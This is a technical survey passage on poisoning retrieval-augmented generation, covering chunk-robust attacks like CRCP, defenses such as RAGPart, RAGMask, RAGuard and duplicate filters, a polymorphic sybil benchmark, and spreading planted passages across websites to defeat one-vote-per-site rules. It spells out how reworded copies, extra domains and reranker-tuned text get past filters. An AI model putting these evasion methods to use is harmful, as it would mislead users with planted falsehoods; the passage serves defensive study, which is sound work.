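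Lengthening the list to k = 20 helped the vote but not a reader that receives all the passages together. The attack succeeded against the vote in 20.5% of exposed cases, compared with 51.2% at k = 5 in the main experiment. The k = 20 result comes from a single seed and a larger initial pool. The longer list also had drawbacks, since the undefended system's accuracy without an attack was only 20.4% and a vote needs 20 calls to the reader.

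Zhang and colleagues found the same for undefended systems. On the original Natural Questions collection, most attacks stayed effective as k rose from 5 to 30, because few passages contain the correct answer and the additional passages retrieved were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded collections, raising k brought in more planted passages but also more correct ones, so most attacks did not become more successful.

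A longer list helps a vote only while it adds useful genuine passages. Suppose the whole collection contains six passages that date a bridge to 1932. Seven planted passages that give 1947 will outvote them no matter how far the operator raises k. The attacker can also plant more passages as k grows. A majority of the retrieved passages is three at k = 5 and eleven at k = 20, and an attacker with a language model can easily generate the extra eight.

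### Chunks and rerankers

The experiments so far treat a planted document as one passage. Many production systems cut documents into fixed-length chunks and retrieve the chunks. They often add a reranker, usually a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. Reranking is slower than comparing embeddings, so systems apply it only to a shortlist.

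Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared attacks on a system with only a retriever and on one with chunking and reranking. The figures are attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the reader:

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
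| CRCP (the paper's own attack) | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The older attacks fail because they adapt a whole document to the question, and splitting it into chunks can separate the text that matches the question from the text that gives the false answer. To measure this effect, Nie and colleagues divide the similarity score of the best chunk by that of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, about 20 English words, the median ratio was 0.30 to 0.34 for the three older attacks. Nie and colleagues estimate that a chunk reliably survives reranking at a ratio of about 0.70.

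CRCP simulates different chunk sizes and shifted boundaries while it adjusts the planted text, and optimizes for both the retriever and the reranker. Its median was 0.81 at 128 characters and 0.95 at 512. Optimizing for the reranker matters a great deal, since a version that targeted only the retriever succeeded 14.2% of the time. CRCP requires more knowledge than PoisonedRAG, because the attacker needs either open models of the same type as the victim's or the ability to query the reranker's scores.

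For voting defenses, the structure of a CRCP document is more worrying than the attack's success rate. Each document consists of several passages, and each passage mentions the question and supports the false answer on its own. If a voting system treats each chunk as a passage, with one vote per chunk, a single document could cast several votes. A certificate for k′ = 1 would then cover one planted chunk, which may be only part of a planted document. This follows from how the votes work, but Nie and colleagues did not test it. They ran CRCP against four other defenses, none of which gives each passage a vote, and it succeeded 65–86% of the time.

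An operator could close this gap by counting one vote per document. The attacker would then have to plant several documents, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

Rerankers may protect less against flooding than the table suggests. Nie and colleagues note that rerankers favour coherent passages that answer the question directly, and the plain false statements that Li and colleagues planted fit that description. When Li and colleagues ranked the pool with a cross-encoder instead of Contriever, attack success against the undefended reader fell only from 55.8% to 47.0%.

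*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026) also finds that a reranker makes earlier attacks much weaker. The paper's new attack makes very small changes to a readable false document so that it passes the reranker, and one such document can be enough.

### Partitioning and masking documents

*RAGPart & RAGMask* proposes two defenses that aim to lower occupancy before any passage reaches the reader. Both target planted documents that rank high because of a small piece of added text, such as a copied question or a string of optimized tokens.

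RAGPart rests on a property of embedding models. Some of them learn during training to give a random excerpt an embedding similar to that of the whole document, and others turn out to behave the same way. The defense works as follows:

1. Cut each document into N fragments and compute an embedding for each.
2. For every combination of c fragments, average the embeddings. With N = 5 and c = 3, this gives ten versions of each document.
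3. Search once with each combination, which produces ten lists of k documents.
4. Keep the k documents that appear in the most lists.

An added string sits in only a few fragments, so averaging dilutes its effect on the document's score.

The method is based on a certified defense for classifiers that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. A classifier makes one decision, so an attacker who controls fewer than half of the votes cannot change the result when all the other votes agree. But retrieval returns a list, and a document can enter the final list without appearing in most of the lists that were combined to produce it.

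Suppose there are ten lists of five documents. Four genuine documents appear in all ten lists. The fifth document is a planted one in four lists, and each of two other genuine documents in three lists. The planted document takes fifth place in the final list with 40% of the votes. According to the paper, returning a single document would restore the guarantee but make the retriever much less useful.

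It does prove a weaker result, which assumes that the lists agree with one another when there is no attack. Let n_a be the number of planted documents and n_p the number of poisoned fragments in each. If a combination is harmful only when it contains at least two poisoned fragments, RAGPart excludes all planted documents when

$$\binom{N}{c} - \binom{N-n_p}{c} - n_p\binom{N-n_p}{c-1} < \frac{1}{n_a+1}\binom{N}{c}.$$

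With N = 5, c = 3 and two poisoned fragments, three of the ten combinations are harmful. The limit on harmful combinations is 5 for one planted document, 3.3 for two and 2.5 for three, so the condition fails at three planted documents, the number that Li and colleagues used. Flooding weakens the guarantee even when only a small part of each planted document is poisoned.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs. It hides one short stretch of each document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then reranks the cleaned documents and keeps the top k. In tests with four embedding models, RAGPart reduced retrieval of planted documents slightly more, while RAGMask kept more of the genuine ones but needed more computation.

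The attack success rate in these tests is the exposure rate, the share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted document. No language model wrote any answers. The planted documents started as randomly chosen irrelevant texts, which the attack then made retrievable. In a flood, by contrast, every sentence of a planted passage can be on topic.

The paper acknowledges this limit, giving the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin, which neither defense can remove. An embedding captures what a text is about but does not reliably show whether it is true. On the bridge question, every fragment of a passage that gives 1947 matches the question about as well as the corresponding fragment of a passage that gives 1932. Hiding the sentence about the opening would lower both passages' scores similarly.

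### Retrieving more and filtering

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAGuard, which retrieves N passages, where N is larger than k, and then applies filters to them. It splits each passage into two halves and computes the perplexity of each half, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. Garbled or mismatched text tends to have high perplexity.

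RAGuard removes a passage if its two halves differ unusually in perplexity, if either half has unusually high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. It sets the thresholds from a random sample of the collection, and the suggested setting marks the most extreme 2.5% of values as unusual. The k highest-ranked remaining passages go to the reader. If none remain, the system retrieves a longer list and tries again.

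Cheng and colleagues argue that the longer list dilutes the planted passages. But the reader still receives only the top k passages that survive filtering. If the filters remove nothing, these are the same k passages as before. The extra passages only replace those the filters remove, so the protection depends entirely on the filters.

Fluent false passages are hard for a perplexity filter to catch. *RAGPart & RAGMask* reports a perplexity of 143 for ordinary Natural Questions documents and 989 for documents with tokens optimized against Contriever. Documents with a copied question scored 119, and documents paraphrased by a trained language model to be retrievable scored 74, so both looked more natural than the genuine text. Comparing the halves of a passage may catch an awkward join between a copied question and a claim, but a passage written as continuous prose has no such join.

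The similarity filter has a different problem. If the system compares the sample with the same question, as the description suggests, the filter removes genuine and planted passages alike. The collection has 2.7 million passages, so the most similar 2.5% are about 67,000 passages, which include every passage in an ordinary top-N list. The paper reports strong detection against several attacks, including adaptive ones, so the experiments presumably set this threshold differently.

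RAGuard also comes with a theorem. Let ρ now be the planted share of the whole collection and β the chance that a planted passage passes all three filters. The theorem assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its k passages are genuine. If ρβ is below ½, accuracy is then at least

$$1 - e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho\beta\right)^2 \rho\beta.$$

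The theorem treats ρβ as the chance that a retrieved passage is planted and has survived the filters. This would be correct if the retriever picked passages at random, but it picks the ones that match the question best. The bound is also very weak. For k = 5 it guarantees at most 3% accuracy, when ρβ is 1/6, and it falls towards zero as the planted share shrinks. Three planted passages in the Natural Questions collection give a ρ of about one in a million. The condition then holds even if the filters remove nothing, but the guaranteed accuracy is less than one in a million. The three passages may still fill three of the five places in the list.

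## Rewording copies to pass duplicate filters

The easiest way to plant six agreeing passages is to write one and copy it five times. A near-duplicate filter, which keeps one passage from each set of copies, would reduce those six passages to a single vote. Such filters are useful even without an attacker, because ordinary collections contain many copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most were wire stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner.

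An attacker can respond by rewording each copy. How well this works depends on how the filter compares texts.

### How duplicate filters compare texts

The simplest filter computes a hash of each text, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others, and keeps only one text per hash. Changing a single comma produces a different hash. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), which proposes another poisoning attack, describes this filtering as common practice when operators build a collection. Zou and colleagues applied the filter to PoisonedRAG, and the attack's success rates did not change, because GPT-4 had written each planted passage separately.

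Other filters measure how much two texts overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The table compares the planted sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in 1947", which has seven distinct words, with three other sentences.

| Other sentence | Shared words | Words in either | J |
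|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to cars in 1947 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Traffic first crossed in 1947 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| The bridge opened to traffic in 1932 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.60 treats the first and third sentences as duplicates of the planted one and misses the second. It links two sentences that contradict each other and fails to link two that make the same claim. This could help an attacker who copies a genuine passage and changes only the year. If the filter keeps the higher-ranked passage of each pair, as *GuardRAG*'s filter does, it would delete the genuine passage whenever the altered copy ranks higher. This is an inference from the rule, not a reported attack.

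Many filters compare runs of several consecutive words, called shingles, instead of single words. This makes the test stricter, because changing one word breaks every shingle that contains it. A 100-word passage with no repeated phrases has 96 five-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of them and lowers J to 91/101, or 0.90. Changing five widely spaced words lowers J to 71/121, or 0.59. If the filter compared single words, the same five changes would lower J only to about 0.87 in a passage with 70 distinct words.

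Comparing every pair of passages is too slow for a large collection. The Natural Questions passages alone form 3.6 trillion pairs. MinHash estimates J from short signatures. It puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of a passage's shingles comes first. *LSHBloom* (2024) explains that two passages have the same first shingle with probability J. Any shingle in their combined set is equally likely to come first, and the passages match only if that shingle is in both. The fraction of matches across 64 random orders estimates J with a standard error of about 0.06 when J is 0.6.

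A second step avoids comparing all the signatures with one another. The system cuts each signature into b bands of r values and compares only passages that have at least one identical band, as *SEDD* (2025) describes for very large datasets. The chance that a pair reaches this comparison is

$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

With 16 bands of four values, a pair with J = 0.6 has an 89% chance of becoming a candidate, and a pair with J = 0.32 has a 16% chance. Some systems then check the candidates more closely. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also required an edit similarity above 0.8, meaning that the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other is less than a fifth of the longer text's length. SimHash, an alternative to MinHash, gives similar texts codes that differ in only a few bits.

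All of these methods compare wording. A filter can also compare the embeddings of two passages and delete one if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, which *GuardRAG* sets at 0.98. Since embeddings represent meaning, this filter can detect a copy that shares few words with the original. It can also delete one of two genuine reports of the same fact.

### The claim survives a rewrite

Identical copies are easy to remove because the remaining copy contains the same information, so an honest collection loses only repetition. In one test, *GuardRAG* added near-identical copies of correct passages to lists with no planted text. The filter removed an average of 2.2 passages per question, and accuracy stayed at 90%.

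Rewording works because a language model can express a fact, such as the bridge's opening in 1947, in many different ways. Metales and colleagues tested a MinHash filter on 200 news articles. When they edited the articles as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%, the filter linked 92% of the copies to their originals. When three language models rewrote the articles and kept every fact, name and number, it linked none. The median J was 0.81 for the edited copies and 0.04 to 0.06 for the rewrites.

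*CPA-RAG* (2025), an attack that varies its planted passages by using several models and prompts to write them, reports that duplicate filtering lowered its success rate by an average of 6.5% and PoisonedRAG's by 19.2%. Exact hashing had no effect on PoisonedRAG, so this filter presumably also caught texts that were not identical.

### The polymorphic sybil benchmark

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) introduces a public test set of reworded copies. Sybil passages come from one party but appear to come from independent sources, and "polymorphic" means the passages in a group are worded differently. The attacker can add passages to the collection but cannot change existing ones, and can query the retriever and the reader without knowing their internal workings.

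For each question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote six passages of about 100 words that support one wrong answer. A group had to meet three conditions:

1. Each passage supports the attacker's answer.
2. No two passages have a word-level Jaccard similarity above 0.8. The pipeline regenerated groups that exceeded this limit.
3. Fewer than three of the six passages support only the correct answer, according to a verifier model, Qwen2.5-72B.

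The final passages were much less similar than the second condition requires, with a mean similarity of 0.32 and a maximum of 0.60. The main test set has 3,145 questions, 1,145 from Natural Questions and 2,000 from HotpotQA. The group passed all the checks for 2,982 of them. Lee and Kim built two more sets in the same way from TriviaQA (1,398 questions) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2,696 questions).

The third condition is looser than the first. A group can pass with two passages that support the correct answer, and a passage that supports neither answer does not count against the group. Lee and Kim checked 100 released groups by hand and found that 76 fully met a strict standard of support. In 92 groups, at least a majority of the passages met it, and four groups were degenerate.

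### What the filters caught

For 500 of the questions, Lee and Kim also made groups of six nearly identical passages and compared how often each filter flagged the two kinds of group. The last column gives the share of genuine passage pairs on the same topic that each filter wrongly flagged.

| Filter | Identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Genuine pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, J of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
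| Embedding cosine of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding cosine of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding cosine of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-2 perplexity below 100 | 95.7% | 99.0% | not reported |
| Rewording the question | 100% | 100% | not reported |

The word-overlap result follows largely from how the groups were chosen. An earlier stage of the pipeline had already limited overlap to 0.6, so a filter at 0.60 could hardly find anything. Lee and Kim did not test lower thresholds. Still, the result shows that a small model can produce thousands of groups below a given limit without losing the shared claim, and an attacker could presumably aim for a lower limit.

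The embedding filter did much better. At a threshold of 0.95, it caught six out of seven reworded groups and flagged fewer than one genuine pair in 50. Reworded copies therefore evade filters that compare words but only partly evade those that compare meaning. Li and colleagues cite the benchmark as showing that varied wording defeats cosine filters, but its figures support this only at very high thresholds. In their own experiments, however, cosine deduplication barely reduced attack success.

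Part of this difference may come from how the planted passages were written. Lee and Kim's pipeline paraphrases a shared template, which probably keeps the six embeddings close together. Li and colleagues' three passages made the same claim in different words. The embedding models and thresholds may also have differed, and a cosine of 0.95 in one model is not comparable to 0.95 in another.

The last two rows of the table are less useful than they appear. The perplexity check flags unusually predictable text, but many genuine passages may be just as predictable, so the 99% means little without a false-positive rate. The other check rewords the question before the search and counts a detection if the retriever still returns at least one planted passage. Any relevant genuine passage would also still be returned, so the result mainly shows that the retriever can find planted passages when the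 user phrases the question differently.

### Deleting genuine agreement

A lower cosine threshold produces false matches in more lists than the pairwise false-positive rates suggest, because a list of ten passages contains 45 pairs. If errors were independent and all ten passages were genuine and on the same topic, the filter would make at least one false match in 9% of lists at a threshold of 0.99, in 56% at 0.95 and in almost all lists at 0.90, where it would average five or six per list. Real errors are probably not independent, since one very typical passage may resemble several others, but the rate per list would still be far above the rate per pair.

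Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 increases detection of reworded groups from 2.0% to 85.8% and raises the false-positive rate ninefold, from 0.2% to 1.8%. Catching most of the remaining 14.2% requires a threshold of 0.90, which raises the false-positive rate by a further factor of almost seven. Lee and Kim instead attribute the ninefold rise to catching that last 14.2%.

False matches matter to a voting defense because each one removes a genuine vote. Suppose the top ten passages for the bridge question include five reworded passages that give 1947, four that give 1932 and one that gives 1931. The table shows the votes after a duplicate filter has run.

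| Passages the filter merges | Votes for 1932 | Votes for 1947 | Votes for 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The planted ones only | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All passages that give the same year | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A filter that merges only the planted passages restores the correct answer. A filter that merges every set of agreeing passages leaves a three-way tie, even if it identifies each shared claim correctly. Voting counts agreement, so merging all agreeing passages also removes the evidence for the correct answer. Matching claims alone can't prevent this, because two passages can make the same claim whether or not one party wrote both.

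Metales and colleagues tried a different test for pairs of news reports, which measures the share of people, places and organizations named in a later report that do not appear in an earlier, similar one. A reporter who gathers information separately usually adds some new names, while a rewrite usually adds none. On the rewrites and 100 independent reports, the test had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, which is the chance that it ranks a random rewrite and a random independent report in the right order. The embedding models they compared rated independent reports nearly as similar to the original as rewrites, but the best one separated the two kinds about as well as the new test. The test recognized only 17% of real articles that newspapers had derived from a common source.

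They also inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and tested a filter that passes only one report from each detected set of copies to a judge, a language model that decides whether to accept a claim. Without the filter, the 14-billion-parameter model phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread by plain copies, 14% spread by rewrites and 34% spread by rewrites with invented details. Attackers can easily exploit this weakness to invented details, because making up a new name takes almost no effort. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by only 2.4 percentage points for phi4 but by 10 for the much smaller Llama 3.2.

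Reworded copies cause a different problem for defenses that score all the retrieved passages together rather than one pair at a time. *GuardRAG* tested this by adding reworded versions of correct passages. The duplicate filter, with a threshold of 0.98, removed none of them. A later step that removes tight groups of similar passages deleted 3.6 passages per question, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

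### Four possible outcomes

Lee and Kim also measured what reworded copies do to the reader. They sort each answer into one of four categories, shown here with the bridge question:

- **Correct answer:** 1932.
- **Attacker's answer:** 1947.
- **Refusal:** "Unknown" or a similar reply.
- **Other wrong answer:** any other year, such as 1950.

The attack success rate counts only the second category. If a system stops answering because its documents conflict, the attack has damaged it, but the attack success rate stays at zero. Reporting accuracy as well shows that correct answers were lost, but not whether the system refused or gave a false answer.

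To separate the reader's behaviour from the retriever's, Lee and Kim fixed the contents of the top ten: six planted passages, two genuine passages that support the correct answer and two genuine filler passages. They call this Forced Exposure. For the 500 questions with both kinds of group, Qwen2.5-72B gave these answers:

| Outcome | Identical copies | Reworded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
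| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Refusal | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Rewording the copies raised the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.4 to 22.4. The reader also gave slightly more correct answers with reworded copies than with identical ones, so the increase here came from turning refusals and miscellaneous errors into the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

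Lee and Kim attribute the increase to the apparent independence of reworded passages. That is plausible, but the result for identical copies is strange. When six of ten passages repeated one false claim, the reader gave other wrong answers ten times as often as the claimed one. One possible reason is that the original passage supports the attacker's answer only vaguely, so all its copies do too, whereas a reworded group may include a passage that states the answer clearly. Another is the scoring, which requires an exact match with an accepted form of the answer after minor clean-up. "Summer 1947" would count as another wrong answer if the accepted form were "1947".

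Studies of other models differ on how much rewording adds. Metales and colleagues asked four models whether false claims about invented people were true. They gave the models one report, three identical reports or three reworded reports, each attributed to a different invented outlet. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical | Three reworded |
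|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

Identical copies were effective in this test, and they swayed Llama 3.2 more than reworded copies did. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the pattern that Lee and Kim describe. The test included no genuine reports contradicting the claim, so the task was easier for an attacker than Forced Exposure.

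*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared paraphrases of one document with distinct documents on yes-or-no questions where all the documents opposed the model's own belief. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 76.5% of cases with paraphrases and in 67.6% with distinct documents. With only one or two documents, though, the model began to change its answer only when the evidence was distinct. A model may therefore give several versions of one source at least as much weight as several separate sources.

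### Results for five readers

The main experiment used five language models and all 2,982 groups. It tested both Forced Exposure and an ordinary attack in which the six planted passages joined the candidate pool before reranking. The table gives the results as percentages for one of the two retrieval systems, which combines E5 embeddings with a cross-encoder.

| Reader | Correct, no attack | Correct, ordinary attack | Attacker's answer, ordinary attack | Correct, Forced Exposure | Attacker's answer, Forced Exposure | Refusal, Forced Exposure | Other wrong answer, Forced Exposure |
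|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7 | 34.9 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 21.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4 | 32.0 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 48.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9 | 27.3 | 21.7 | 13.9 | 22.2 | 42.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 48.3 | 23.3 |

In the ordinary attack, an average of 3.75 of the six planted passages reached the top ten with this retrieval system, and 4.0 with the other, which uses ColBERT. The planted passages were therefore usually a minority of the top ten, but the readers still gave the attacker's answer to 15–22% of the questions, compared with about 1% without an attack.

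Readers with similar attack success rates can respond differently when the attack fails. Under Forced Exposure, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B gave the attacker's answer almost equally often, but Qwen refused nearly twice as often, and GPT-OSS gave other wrong answers far more often. Part of the gap in other wrong answers is an artefact of the scoring, which counts a cut-off reply as another wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B hit its 256-token limit on 14–23% of these questions.

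Lee and Kim emphasize that 47–66% of replies in the ordinary attack were refusals or other wrong answers, which the attack success rate does not count. Most of these replies would have occurred anyway. Without an attack, the two categories made up 52–71% of replies, and their combined share fell under the ordinary attack for every reader and both retrieval systems.

Tracking individual questions gives better evidence. Of the questions a reader answered correctly without an attack, it still answered only 22–30% correctly under Forced Exposure. It gave the attacker's answer to 21–27% of these questions, refused to answer 17–46% and gave another wrong answer to 10–27%. The attack success rate thus captures only about 27–38% of the correct answers that each reader lost. Some of the loss may come from having fewer genuine passages in the fixed list. The experiment can't rule this out because it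 has no control with the same four genuine passages and no planted ones.

Results on the other two question sets were qualitatively similar. The attacker's answer appeared in 28.2% of replies on average on TriviaQA, which has short factual questions, compared with 19.6% on the main set and 17.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Across the three sets, the rate varied by less than three percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B and by 16 for GPT-4o-mini.

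### Limits of the benchmark

Every group has six passages, and Forced Exposure always combines six planted passages with two correct ones and two fillers, so the results do not show how the reader's errors change with two planted passages or with five correct ones. The comparison with identical copies covers only 500 questions and one reader.

Strict matching lowers the measured accuracy. When Lee and Kim accepted any reply that contained the correct answer, accuracy rose by 4.6 to 13.4 points, though the shifts between outcomes changed by at most two points. One of the authors also rechecked 250 replies that the scoring had classed as other wrong answers in the experiments without an attack. Of these, 15% contained the correct answer, but the scoring had failed to extract it.

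Some of the planted groups are weak, so the benchmark may understate how well the attack works. On the 76 groups that fully supported the attacker's answer, attack success was on average 3.6 points higher than on the whole set, and 7.7 points higher for Qwen2.5-72B. At an earlier stage, the passages in about a third of the groups mostly supported a wrong answer other than the intended one, and Lee and Kim changed the target to match. A stronger model than an 8-billion-parameter Llama would probably write more consistent groups.

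The benchmark does not measure a voting defense, because the readers received all ten passages together. If every passage gave the answer it was supposed to support, the attacker would win a vote under Forced Exposure six to two. If a duplicate filter reduced the planted group to one passage, the correct answer would win two to one, as long as the filter did not also merge the two correct passages.

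### Newer readers

No one appears to have published runs of the benchmark on frontier models from 2026. *GuardRAG* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but against older attacks. The closest evidence is about whether a model can discount copies once someone has identified them.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four recent models small artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is correct 65% of the time. The prompt states which reports share a source and how strongly they depend on one another. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 puzzles where the reports were in fact independent given the truth. The smaller GPT-6 Luna did so in only 165 of them.

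Following the rule increased the squared distance between the two stronger models' estimates and the correct probability by 0.044 on those puzzles. The estimates got worse because the rule discarded independent evidence. A filter that deletes genuine agreement does the same harm.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes to enforce the discount on repeated evidence outside the model, by sorting the retrieved records into groups before the model receives them. The discount then does not depend on how well the model follows instructions, but someone still has to supply the groups.

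Older models may accept false claims from reworded copies even when the copies are correctly labeled. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims. When the reports were reworded and the note said they were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97%. A poisoned collection contains no such notes. The system can usually judge who wrote a passage only from the site name and web address, and an attacker with several sites can vary those too.

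## Spreading copies across websites to pass source-diversity checks

A system that cannot recognize reworded copies by their text can still check where each passage came from. The usual rule gives each website one vote, however many of its passages reach the top-k. Some systems instead cap the number of passages per site before passing the list to the reader model, or rerank the list for diversity. These rules work well against an attacker who uses a single site.

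### One vote per site on the bridge question

Suppose each of the ten genuine passages comes from a different website, and five planted passages giving 1947 reach the top ten. As before, this leaves four votes for 1932 and one for 1931. The table compares two ways of placing the five planted passages on websites.

| | All five on one site | Each on its own site |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the attacker writes | 5 | 5 |
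| Websites the attacker needs | 1 | 5 |
| Votes for 1947, no cap | 5 | 5 |
| Votes for 1947, one vote per site | 1 | 5 |
| Votes for 1932 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer with the cap | 1932 | 1947 |

A cap during retrieval works even better when the planted passages all come from one site. The retriever skips the four surplus planted passages and takes genuine ones instead, so 1932 wins by six votes to one. When the planted passages are spread across five sites, neither version of the cap changes the result.

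One attack needs four more websites than the other, and an ordinary domain name costs roughly ten dollars a year. Getting four unknown sites into the top results may be harder than buying the domains if the search engine takes a site's reputation into account. ReliabilityRAG's rank-based weighting relies on that difficulty. The attacker may not need to buy domains, because anyone can post on forums, wikis and publishing platforms.

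The operator also has to decide what counts as one site. If the rule counts full host names, the owner of one domain can create any number of subdomains and collect a vote for each. If it counts registered domains, thousands of unrelated bloggers on one hosting platform share one vote. In a company wiki, every page has the same domain, so the rule would have to count authors or accounts instead.

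A cap can also remove genuine votes. If the passages at ranks 1 and 5 come from the same encyclopedia, they count as one vote. This leaves 1932 with four votes, tied with four planted passages on four sites. Without the cap, 1932 would win five to four.

Diversity reranking takes a different approach. It builds the list one passage at a time, choosing the passage p with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, s(q,p) - (1-\lambda) \max_{p' \in S} s(p,p'),$$

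where s is similarity, S is the set of passages already chosen and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and variety. The second term penalizes a passage for resembling one already on the list. The formula uses only text, so the number of sites is irrelevant to it, and it has the same weaknesses as a duplicate filter.

### What a domain name proves

John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the general problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Peer-to-peer systems often give the same task to several remote computers so that one faulty machine cannot spoil the result. This protection fails if one machine poses as several. Douceur showed that without a central authority to verify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

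Two of Douceur's results apply directly to websites. First, a system can demand proof of resources, such as computation or storage, before it accepts an identity, but an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ρ identities. If the required resource is the money to run a website, an attacker with a hundred times a hobbyist's budget can get a hundred votes. Second, a system can accept newcomers when q accepted identities vouch for them, but an attacker who controls q identities can vouch for an unlimited number. A rule that trusts any site cited by three trusted sites has this weakness.

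Domain names have a central authority, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which Douceur mentions as one that some systems rely on implicitly. ICANN's system ensures that a name belongs to one holder at a time, but it does not limit how many names a holder may have, as a defense that gives each domain one vote would require.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Agreement is evidence because independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and that each source is right with probability p. If n independent sources agree, the probability that they are right is

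$$\frac{p^n}{p^n + (1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each source independently judges it correctly with probability 0.7. The probability that the claim is true is then 70% if one source supports it, 84% if two do and 99% if five do. If four of the five sources copied the first, it stays at 70%.

Websites often copy from one another even when no attacker is involved. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, cite two false stories that spread this way, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), proposed detecting copiers by the false answers they share. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful, independent sources often share true answers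 but rarely share the same false one.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about everyone. The third is wrong about three people, the fourth copies it exactly, and the fifth copies it with one change. A majority vote therefore gets the same three people wrong.

For each pair of sources, the method counts the true answers they share (k_t), the false answers they share (k_f) and the answers on which they differ (k_d). The probability that one copies from the other is

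$$\left[1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{k_d}\right]^{-1}.$$

Here α is the probability of copying before any answers are compared, ε the error rate of an independent source, n the number of possible false answers and c the share of its answers that a copier copies. On real data, Dong and colleagues used α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8. With these values, each shared true answer multiplies the odds against copying by 0.83, each shared false answer by 0.0025 and each differing answer by 5. The first two sources share three true answers and differ on two, so the probability of copying is about 2%. The third and fourth share two true answers and three false ones, so copying is almost certain.

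The method then counts a copier's vote as 1 − c, or 0.2. If it recognized four of the five planted bridge passages as copies of the fifth, 1947 would have 1.8 votes and 1932 would win with four.

But the formula depends on which answers are false, and the system infers that from the vote. The method therefore alternates between estimating the truth and estimating which sites copy. Two new sites that answer 1947 and have only the bridge in common share a single answer. If the system treats 1947 as false, the formula gives a 99% probability of copying. If it treats 1947 as true, the probability is 23%, barely above the starting value, and any two sites that answer 1932 share a "false" answer and look like copiers. A system that starts from a majority for 1947 could end up discounting the genuine votes.

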